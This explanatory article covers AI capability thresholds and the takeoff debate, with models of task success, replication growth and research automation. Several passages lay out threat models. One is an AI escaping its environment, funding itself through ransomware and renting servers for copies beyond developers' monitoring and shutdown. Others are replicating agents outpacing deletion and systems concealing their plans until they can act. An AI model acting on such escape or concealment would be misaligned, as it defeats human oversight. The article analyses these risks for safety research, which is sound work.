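# Capability thresholds along smooth trends in AI: autonomous replication, independent research and long-horizon work

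## What a capability threshold is

In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability threshold is a level of ability at which something important first becomes possible. The term comes up mostly in a dispute about how the most consequential AI abilities will arrive. Some researchers expect a few of these abilities to appear within a short stretch of progress, even while the underlying skills improve steadily. Others reply that AI competence has grown task by task so far and will probably continue to.

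A job with 32 steps, the same length as a simulated cyberattack that evaluators use to test AI agents, shows how an ability could appear suddenly like that. Suppose an agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal) has to get a copy of a program running on a rented server, and each step depends on the one before. An agent that completes 31 steps has opened an account, paid the bill, copied the files and configured the machine, but cannot start the program. An agent that completes all 32 has a working copy, even though the two are nearly equal on any sensible measure of skill.

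In many other jobs, nearly complete work is still valuable. A report with 31 of its 32 chapters written is worth almost as much as a finished one. The sharpness of a threshold therefore depends at least as much on the job as on the agent, which is easy to forget when arguing about whether "AI progress" as a whole is smooth.

### Skill, success and consequences

People who argue about thresholds may mean any of three claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

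A *jump in skill* is a break in the trend of the underlying ability. AI Impacts' web page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) measures such a break by extrapolating past progress and converting the new result's distance above the trend line into years of progress at the old rate. By this method, computer chess ratings jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. The method excludes things that happen for the first time, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in that brand's scooters.

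A *threshold in task success* is a rapid rise in success on one whole task while the underlying ability improves steadily. A *threshold in consequences* is a large change in real-world effects caused by a small change in ability.

Success and consequences can change abruptly even when skill improves steadily, as an example also used by AI Impacts shows. Suppose boatbuilders add five kilometres to the range of their boats every year, and the next island is 100 kilometres away. Range rises in a straight line, but no crossing succeeds until it reaches 100 kilometres. If the island has people and metal on it, trade, settlement or war may follow within a few seasons, and a historian who looked only at those effects would guess that somebody had invented a new kind of boat. But a threshold in success does not guarantee one in consequences, because if the island is bare rock, little changes after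 the first crossing.

Consequences can also change abruptly when no single task goes from failure to success. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building AI systems far smarter than people, illustrates this with nuclear fission on its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* In a chain reaction, each neutron leads to the release of some average number of further neutrons. Adding a little uranium can raise that average from just under one to just over one, even though nothing new happens to any individual atom. If the reaction starts with a thousand neutrons, none are left after a thousand generations at an average of 0.99, but there are about 21 million at an average of 1.01. The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents that copy themselves if each copy set up, on average, slightly fewer or slightly more than one successor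 before somebody shut it down.

Company safety policies use "capability threshold" in a more administrative sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy from the AI developer Anthropic, which defines it as a level of capability, set in advance, that signals a meaningful rise in risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in company frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The brief, published by an industry body, acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. A developer can set a capability threshold anywhere along a smooth curve, so its presence in a policy is not evidence of an abrupt change at that point.

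### What an agent is and what a benchmark measures

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, and the model writes an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to a running record and feeds the record back to the model, which writes the next action. The loop stops when the model reports that the task is finished or the budget runs out. An early mistake stays in the record and can spoil every later step, though the model gets many chances to notice and repair it.

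This definition is deliberately minimal, and the field has no agreed one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses a spectrum based on five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, requires that a system adapt, use tools and pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds planning and keeps the clause about oversight. That clause is harmless for most purposes, but it would be a problem here because how much human help a system needs is one of the things in dispute, and a definition should not settle it in advance.

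A benchmark is a standard test, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, that lets anyone compare one AI system with another. It directly measures the share of those tasks that a system gets right under that rule. If the rule gives credit for each step, an agent that stops after 31 of 32 steps scores 97%. An end-to-end test, which counts success only if every step is complete, gives the same agent a score of zero. Whether a threshold appears can therefore depend on the scoring rule, even when the agent's behavior is the same.

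Benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that benchmarks do not provide a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, you cannot say that one model was a big leap and another a small increment. A pupil who scores six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores four, but it does not follow that the first is 50% better. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where perhaps only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts, with scientific discovery, where any success rate above zero might be transformative.

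If Lewis is right, and the argument is hard to fault, claims that skill has or has not jumped are weaker than they look, because a curve that bends on one scale can be straight on another. Claims about success and consequences are stronger because they can rest on facts that don't depend on the choice of scale, such as whether the copy of the program is running on the rented server.

### Three abilities that could be decisive

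An ability is strategically decisive if an AI system that has it changes what everyone else can still do, such as whether people can switch the system off or whether rivals can catch up with its owner. Three abilities are often described this way. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) includes all three in its list of dangerous capabilities for developers to test.

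One threshold is operating without people. A narrower version is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Shevlane and colleagues describe a model that breaks out of its local environment, makes money through online piecework or ransomware, and spends it on cloud computing for more AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that people regard this threshold as decisive because developers ordinarily control a model by monitoring the requests that pass through their servers and, in the last resort, turning the servers off, and neither method works on copies that run elsewhere. The argument assumes that the copies multiply faster than people can find and delete them. If they multiply more slowly, replication is a nuisance rather than something people may be unable to stop.

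Self-sufficiency is the wider form of autonomous replication. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines it as the ability of AI systems to go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. A replicating agent that rents its servers would fail within weeks or months, because people maintain the power stations. To be self-sufficient, AI systems would have to run robots that repair the grid, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. This milestone bears directly on the risk of extinction, because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, holds that it might never exist.

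Another such capability is independent machine-learning research, or AI research automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The worry is that this creates a feedback loop. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), progress accelerates if a given proportional improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research that the software then does, and slows down if the return is less than proportional. This return plays the same role as the neutron multiplication factor in a chain reaction. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, writes that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on the rest. Cotra says many sceptics expect automated science to speed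 research up modestly or only keep it from stagnating, in which case the capability would be valuable but not decisive. Cotra also describes milestones for the degree of automation, from AI making some progress alone to human involvement slowing it down.

Shevlane and colleagues define long-horizon planning as making plans with many interdependent steps, in many fields and in unfamiliar settings, and revising them sensibly when something or someone gets in the way. Researchers track a related quantity, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Long-horizon planning is not dangerous in itself, and it matters mostly because replication and research both require long chains of dependent steps. An agent that loses track of its work after an hour can do neither on its own, even if it performs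 well within that hour.

Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. The agent stuck at the last of 32 steps needs only one person willing to start the program. For many harms, then, the threshold for an AI system with a human accomplice comes earlier than the threshold for the system acting alone, and reaching the first gives some warning of the second.

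### Why warning time matters

If abilities arrive gradually, developers can study a weak version of a dangerous ability before they face a strong one. They can test weaker models, forecast what the next one will do and have safeguards working before it exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's safety plan, explicitly relies on this expectation, which it calls "approximate continuity". One of its examples is strengthening the sealed environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out of them. The plan allows for sudden improvements as long as no model goes from incapable to reliable in a single jump, the surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each is confined to a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit it.

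If a capability arrived suddenly, developers would have no chance to learn from weaker versions first. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company's practice changed with its expectations. When OpenAI expected a single discontinuous moment, it treated weak systems with outsized caution and at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Now that it expects a series of steadily more useful systems, it releases them and learns from their use, and holds that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Expecting gradual rather than sudden progress also shifts the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the new account tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported.

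Gradual progress can still be fast, though *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that gradual is easily confused with slow. DeepMind's assumption is about progress per unit of computing power, data and research effort, not progress per year. If AI systems supply the research effort, progress that is smooth by this measure could take only months. A writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes the race to superintelligence, makes a similar complaint in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. OpenAI calls progress continuous, but also expects AI to begin, within a few years, to change the world more than the past five centuries did. People could predict a change that large and still be unable to manage it.

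Even when a skill improves slowly and smoothly, people get warning of a threshold only if they measure the skill and know where the threshold lies. The boatbuilders know the distance to the island, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore concludes that governments must act well before the danger is visible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

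### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually may concern a break in skill, in task success or in consequences. Arguments and mathematical models can show that a threshold could exist, and under what conditions. Controlled experiments on models of increasing size come closest to a direct test for breaks in skill. Benchmarks track many skills over the years, subject to Lewis's points about their scales. Capability tests, in which agents attempt replication or a simulated cyberattack from start to finish, bear on task success. Trials with human developers and the records of AI companies measure how much AI adds to research, which is where a feedback loop would first become visible. Incidents and deployments involving agents that work without people are the nearest thing to evidence about consequences. Safety policies record where developers have set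 their thresholds, and so what they expect and fear.

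## Arguments for and against sudden decisive abilities

Long before there were language models worth testing, researchers argued over whether decisive AI abilities would arrive suddenly. They call the subject takeoff, which AI Impacts describes as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a sudden takeoff, and the economist Robin Hanson argued for a gradual one. Hanson expected AI to begin as computer copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's position less relevant now. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, has since taken over the gradualist side.

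In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that before anybody builds incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. He also argues that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the incredibly intelligent AI would.

Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) and mostly accepted that precursors would exist. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect.

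### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the chimpanzee, which he estimates has at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it cannot have added very many since the two lineages split. Yet those few genes turned an animal that chipped handaxes and outwitted its rivals into one whose descendants could master nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy with no further change to the brain. So some small changes to a mind's design must bring very wide ability, and AI developers could hit on one.

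Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that later mattered. Selection steadily changes the traits it favours, but other traits can change abruptly. Chimpanzees cannot build power stations because nothing selected them for usefulness. AI developers do select for usefulness, so it should rise fairly steadily. AI Impacts gives the same reply and also questions the comparison itself, because people may owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to superior individual brains.

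Yudkowsky considers this an argument from ignorance. He argues that evolution's having other aims does not change what it found, and that Christiano has offered no curve showing how the same leap would look with engineers in charge.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply by splitting it into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture (language, imitation and teaching) all along. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful.

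Ngo weighed three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave 45% to the one Christiano's argument needs, that culture would have been useful but evolution failed to select for it. Language is no use to a lone speaker, and selection acts mostly on individuals, so a trait that would have helped the group might never have got started. He gave 40% to the explanation that culture is not worth much until an animal is good at other things. If apes copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts an average of about ten links; at 95%, it lasts about twenty. Because a small gain in accuracy doubles how long traditions last, the benefit of culture would have risen abruptly whatever evolution was selecting for. He gave the remaining 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to acquire before other mental skills are in place.

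Ngo was even more doubtful about the developers. The field of AI neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*, and Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted its value to chimpanzees. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to a training algorithm. They may train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope for wider skills as a by-product, which puts them in roughly the same position as evolution. If insight and computing power multiply each other's effects, an insight that arrives late will be applied with much more computing power and cause a bigger jump.

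Ngo put 50% on the claim about culture and 30% on the claim about developers. A commenter multiplied these to get a 15% chance that Christiano's reply holds, if it needs both claims, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after so many arguments and counterarguments, he was no longer confident that the dispute was about the right thing.

The best objection in the comments came from Rohin Shah, another AI researcher. Shah's example was a physics student who has never studied abstract algebra, needs it for general relativity and learns it in a few weeks. The student's algebra improves suddenly but their physics does not, because they had been studying physics all along. Similarly, evolution was selecting for reproductive success and got culture late. On this account, even developers no cleverer than evolution would see steady progress in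 usefulness if they kept choosing the more useful system. Ngo replied that culture is ultimately enormously useful for reproduction, so one can equally well describe evolution as having pursued its own goal badly. A third commenter questioned the copying arithmetic. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so the number of teachable skills might grow smoothly as accuracy improves. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive.

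Shah's point is strong for abilities that developers deliberately pursue, such as automating AI research, but weaker for abilities that nobody is selecting for. If a model became able to hide its plans or keep copies of itself running, that ability would probably be a by-product of training for something else, much as the human ability to do nuclear physics was a by-product of selection for making handaxes.

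### A missing ingredient

Perhaps AI lacks one crucial component, and its abilities will jump sharply when somebody finds it. A related idea is the universality threshold, beyond which a system can keep learning by itself and reach any level of ability, given enough time. A system just below the threshold stops improving at some level, however long it runs.

Christiano doubts that a single "secret sauce" exists, because technologies have rarely depended on one and AI applications so far have owed little to isolated insights. He argues that if universality is so useful, designers will sacrifice speed and money to get it early. The first universal systems would then be slow, expensive and weaker than people before improving. He suspected that developers could already build a universal system but had not done so because it would be too slow to be worthwhile.

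Yudkowsky thinks it "very plausibly true" that the first universal systems will be weaker than people, but he sees no reason for them to stay weak for years. He argues that a developer who gets a promising result can run the system on a hundred times as much hardware, whereas an ape could not expand its brain that way. An early universal system might also have superhuman skill in any field with plenty of training data.

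AI Impacts calls the missing-ingredient argument "one algorithm" and finds it weak. People have invented many simple things, yet large leaps in technology are rare. To be convinced, AI Impacts would want strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause leaps. Developers may also already have the algorithm and need only more hardware, in which case progress would likely be steady.

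### Payoff thresholds and competition with people

AI Impacts starts from the low base rate of large jumps in progress. Its researchers had verified only around five advances equal to more than about ten years of previous progress on measures that people care about. On a page written before today's language models, AI Impacts considers eleven reasons why AI might be an exception. It finds none convincing but calls the question open.

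The argument from payoff thresholds, the one about boats and islands, is that steady technical progress can suddenly change what a technology is worth. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical example about guns. Suppose current guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeed, buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money hardly jumps. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it.

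This is a good reply about markets, but it removes the threshold in consequences only by allowing a jump in skill, since the speed of guns still jumps. It also works only if manufacturers know where the threshold lies and want to cross it. Yudkowsky's example of concealment meets neither condition. An AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect to be caught and so would do nothing, while one that could hide everything might act. No customer is paying for that last 5%, and the weaker system's behaviour would give developers little warning.

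Competition with people might create a threshold. Because humans run the world, a system that goes from slightly worse than a human to slightly better could become much more valuable, even if nothing special happens at that level of intelligence. AI Impacts considers this argument weak too, because people differ widely in skill and the gap between people and machines varies from task to task. It would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow on some important dimension.

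Several of the other reasons would make a jump larger but would not cause one. A developer with one advanced system could copy it cheaply and run a great many copies, because training takes far more computing power than running. But all software is cheap to copy, and each new program usually replaces copies of one that was only slightly worse. Bigger brains seem to bring disproportionately large gains, but if more hardware did the same for AI, developers would already have bought it. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could be fast, but most feedback loops die out. AI Impacts is also unpersuaded by the argument that a new technology may start at a high level on some important measure. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, was a leap.

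The argument from uneven skills deserves more credit than AI Impacts gives it. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before it can drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. The reply is that people can use a machine's strengths earlier, as drivers already do with navigation. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for every strength, since a computer's speed doesn't help while a human is still steering. An agent that works without people is in the same position as the car, because its weakest necessary skill holds back all the others until it is good enough.

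### What each side would count as evidence

Under Christiano's proposed test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% that Christiano took as normal.

Yudkowsky predicted that no such four-year doubling would happen, but he thought the test missed the point. He expected growth of about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He argued that regulation and slow adoption hold output down, so designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes months. A long AI boom would therefore count against Yudkowsky, and an abrupt doubling after years of ordinary growth would count against Christiano. The ordinary growth the world has had so far does not by itself settle the disagreement.

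Each also asked the other for historical cases. Christiano asked for clear examples of a secret ingredient, and Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky asked for a precursor with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the impact, and could think of no such precursor to Amazon or Bitcoin. He also said that any fast takeoff would look well precedented in hindsight. He may be right, but then finding precursors can never be evidence against his view.

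The doubling test is less clear-cut than it looks, as Christiano explained in a later reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total almost doubled. A little ordinary growth would complete that doubling, so takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only 1/8, and the economy would have grown by about 12% in the four years before. Takeoff would then count as fast, though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve in both cases.

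Christiano had by then raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, nearly all of it in scenarios close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He gave truly abrupt scenarios less than 10%. He thought the most important unknown was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. In his view, tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the speed of takeoff uncertain.

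### Gradual does not mean slow

The researcher Tom Davidson forecasts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that you wouldn't want to ski down it.

By November 2026 Christiano himself gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a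 month had influenced him, as had an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. In a lecture that month, which BetaKit covered in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, he asked what would happen if AI began producing results in machine learning as it had in mathematics. He thought machine learning was messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but it also attracts far more money.

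The main short-term worry quoted from the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that automation will rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour that goes into AI research. This would not require a missing ingredient. Christiano also saw very little chance of a transition "that looks smooth". Someone who had followed every step might call a year of such rapid change continuous, but a government trying to respond to it probably would not.

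Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all came to expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless progress was deliberately slowed. Forecasters still disagree widely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave it more than 50%.

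### Whether institutions set the pace

Even very rapid progress in AI might change the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to run them.

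They also dispute how close AI is to automating research. Most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, they had leading AI agents write papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. The researchers plan to repeat the trials with better models, and they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research.

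Yudkowsky and Kapoor and colleagues all think that institutions hold back the economic effects of AI. Yudkowsky concludes that the economy will give no warning, while Kapoor and colleagues conclude that society will have time to adapt. Institutions can slow AI more when its use requires other people's cooperation. A hospital has to decide to use a new system, and a regulator has to allow it. A company that automates its own research needs far fewer outsiders to agree, and an agent that copies itself onto stolen servers needs nobody's permission. The institutional argument is therefore stronger for AI's effects on the wider economy than for the abilities that people most often call decisive.

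### Which kind of threshold each argument supports

Of these arguments, only the one about a missing ingredient depends on a break in the underlying trend, since adding the ingredient would cause a jump in skill. The case of humans and chimpanzees mainly supports a threshold in consequences, because a small change in brains preceded an enormous change in power. It is much less certain that individual intelligence also jumped, because so much of what people can do depends on language and on other people.

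A universality threshold primarily concerns task success, since a system either can keep learning unaided or cannot. Crossing the threshold has large consequences only if the system then improves quickly. Payoff thresholds can apply to task success, consequences or both. Competition with people concerns only consequences, as does the reply that institutions will slow everything down.

Years of smooth benchmark results would thus be evidence against the missing-ingredient argument, though someone could still discover such an ingredient at any time. The payoff-threshold argument would be unaffected because it already assumes smooth progress.

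## Models of how steady skill produces a sudden ability

At a payoff threshold, skill improves smoothly but what it achieves changes abruptly. Ordinary arithmetic can produce this pattern even when no ingredient was missing beforehand. It can happen when many skills must all work at once, when something multiplies and its growth factor passes one, or when people do the last part of a job that machines otherwise do. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

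### Many skills at once

If a job needs ten independent skills and an agent gets each one right with probability p, the agent completes the whole job with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.5 it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, at 0.9 about a third of the time, and at 0.99 nine times in ten.

| Chance of getting each skill right | Average number right out of ten | Whole job succeeds | Whole job succeeds if a person supplies five of the skills |
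|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 95% |

The first 40 percentage points of improvement in each skill add about 35 points of success, and the next nine add more than 55. The curve has no jump, and anyone who knew p and the number of skills could have predicted the rise, but someone who tracked only success on whole jobs would have seen almost no improvement for a long time.

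Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an AI system of general quality α completes a step with probability αᵈ, where d is the step's difficulty for AI. A run of unsupervised steps then succeeds with probability α raised to the sum of their difficulties. Two steps with difficulties of 11 and 1 are as likely to fail as two with difficulties of 6 and 6, so uneven difficulty within a job does not make its success rate rise more gradually as α increases.

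They also ask what a cost-cutting firm would do as α rises. In one of their examples, a worker takes 6 units of time to do a hard step (difficulty 11) by hand and 8 to do the easy step after it (difficulty 1). Checking the AI's attempt at the easy step takes 4. Below α = 0.5, the worker does both steps by hand. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step. Above about 0.92, the AI does both, and the worker checks only the final result. At that threshold, the AI gets the hard step right only about 40% of the time, but the worker can reject a bad result and have the AI try again.

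At both thresholds, who does the work changes abruptly, and so does the benefit of further improvement. At 0.92, the time saved per unit of extra quality rises more than 25-fold. The worker's total time does not jump at either threshold, because the old and new arrangements take equally long there. Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar result with a different model in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a machine that takes over one task frees the worker to do the remaining tasks better, so firms may automate several tasks at once even when machine quality improves smoothly.

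The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. The firm uses no AI if easy and hard steps alternate, but if the two easy steps are adjacent, the AI does both, with a single check at the end. In data on actual AI use, they find that the steps people give to AI come in consecutive runs more often than expected by chance. This supports the idea that neighbouring steps affect each other, but it is not evidence that any firm switched suddenly.

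The formula p¹⁰ assumes that every skill is necessary and that failures are independent. Evaluators can check this by measuring each skill separately, multiplying the results and comparing the product with success on the whole job. If the agent does much better than the product, its failures tend to coincide or it is repairing some of them. (Long tasks also repeat the same steps many times, which makes recovery from mistakes more important.)

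### Growth above and below one

The standard comparison for a growth threshold is the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, built in Chicago in 1942. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes it using k, the neutron multiplication factor. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. After adding the 57th layer, the physicists slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each pull until a final pull of twelve inches, when it kept rising. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those 14 doublings, a 16,000-fold increase, came from a k of 1.0006. Yudkowsky had pointed out in a 2008 essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, how different the outcome would have been with a k of 0.9994, which is too low to sustain a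 chain reaction.

For agents that copy themselves, let R be the average number of surviving copies that each running copy yields per generation. The population then changes by a factor of Rⁿ over n generations. After fifty generations, a population of 1,000 copies shrinks to about 77 if R is 0.95 and grows to about 11,500 if R is 1.05.

R determines whether the population grows, and the length of a generation determines how fast. Fifty generations take seven weeks if each lasts a day, and more than four years if each lasts a month. Generation length also made Fermi's pile controllable. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them k would have been below one, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

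Generation length also matters to an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce hugely different behaviour. That difference takes thousands of generations to become huge. After a thousand generations, a population with the first factor has shrunk to 37% of its original size and one with the second has grown only 2.7-fold. After ten thousand, the first has practically vanished and the second has grown almost 22,000-fold. So Yudkowsky's reply works only if the generations are short.

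A growth threshold is even sharper when copying requires many skills. Suppose each copy makes three attempts to set up a successor before somebody deletes it, and each attempt needs the ten skills from the table, so that R = 3p¹⁰. At p = 0.89, R is 0.94 and the population shrinks to about 4% of its original size in fifty generations. Raising p by one percentage point, to 0.90, increases R to 1.05, and the population grows more than ninefold over the same period.

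Luck also matters near the threshold. If the number of successors each copy produces follows a Poisson distribution with mean R = 1.05, a population that starts from a single copy still dies out about nine times in ten. A few failed outbreaks would therefore be weak evidence that R is below one.

The nuclear pile is a better model of replication than of self-improvement. Extra neutrons don't change k, and extra copies need not change R, but an AI system that improves itself changes its own multiplier. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* acknowledges that uranium atoms repeat the same event, while each software improvement has to be a new one. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky adds that uranium bricks will not try to push the control rod back out, and he says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy.

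Many researchers model self-improvement with an equation in which AI capability A grows at a rate of kAʳ, where k is here a constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that growth is exponential if r is 1, slower if r is below 1, and fast enough for A to become infinite in a finite time if r is above 1. In one version, where A measures how efficiently AI uses a fixed stock of computing power, r exceeds 1 if the benefit of adding more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

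A small change in r can greatly change the outcome. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After one year, A is 2.6 if r is 0.9 and 2.9 if r is 1.1, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data. After five years, A is 58 with the lower r and 1,024 with the higher. After ten years, A is 1,024 with the lower r and has reached infinity with the higher.

Some limit would take over before growth became infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a likely one, the minimum time each round of improvement takes, because growth towards infinity requires that time to fall towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a few days, growth may still be extremely fast, but it cannot keep following the formula.

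*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons from the behaviour of a single pile near criticality, which explains very little of that jump. People sometimes treat the pile as evidence that AI skill itself will jump, perhaps because nuclear weapons did. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, and the jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear reactions, which release energy on entirely different scales.

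This assumes that R holds steady as the population grows. R would fall if the copies ran out of servers they could rent or steal, or if defenders got better at finding them. The relevant measurements are how many successors each copy produces, and how long each successor takes, while people are trying to delete them. Whether an agent can copy itself once is only part of that.

### The last human bottleneck

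If a share f of the work on a project becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes 1/(1−f) times as fast. If AI instantly does 90 days of a 100-day project, ten days remain and the speed-up is tenfold. If it does 99, one day remains and the speed-up is a hundredfold. Raising the automated share from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, as does automating the first half of the work.

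Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The assumption that AI does its share of the work instantaneously is a strong one. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of the work gives a speed-up of only about nine. AI research also includes waiting for experiments to run, and clever labour can't eliminate that wait.

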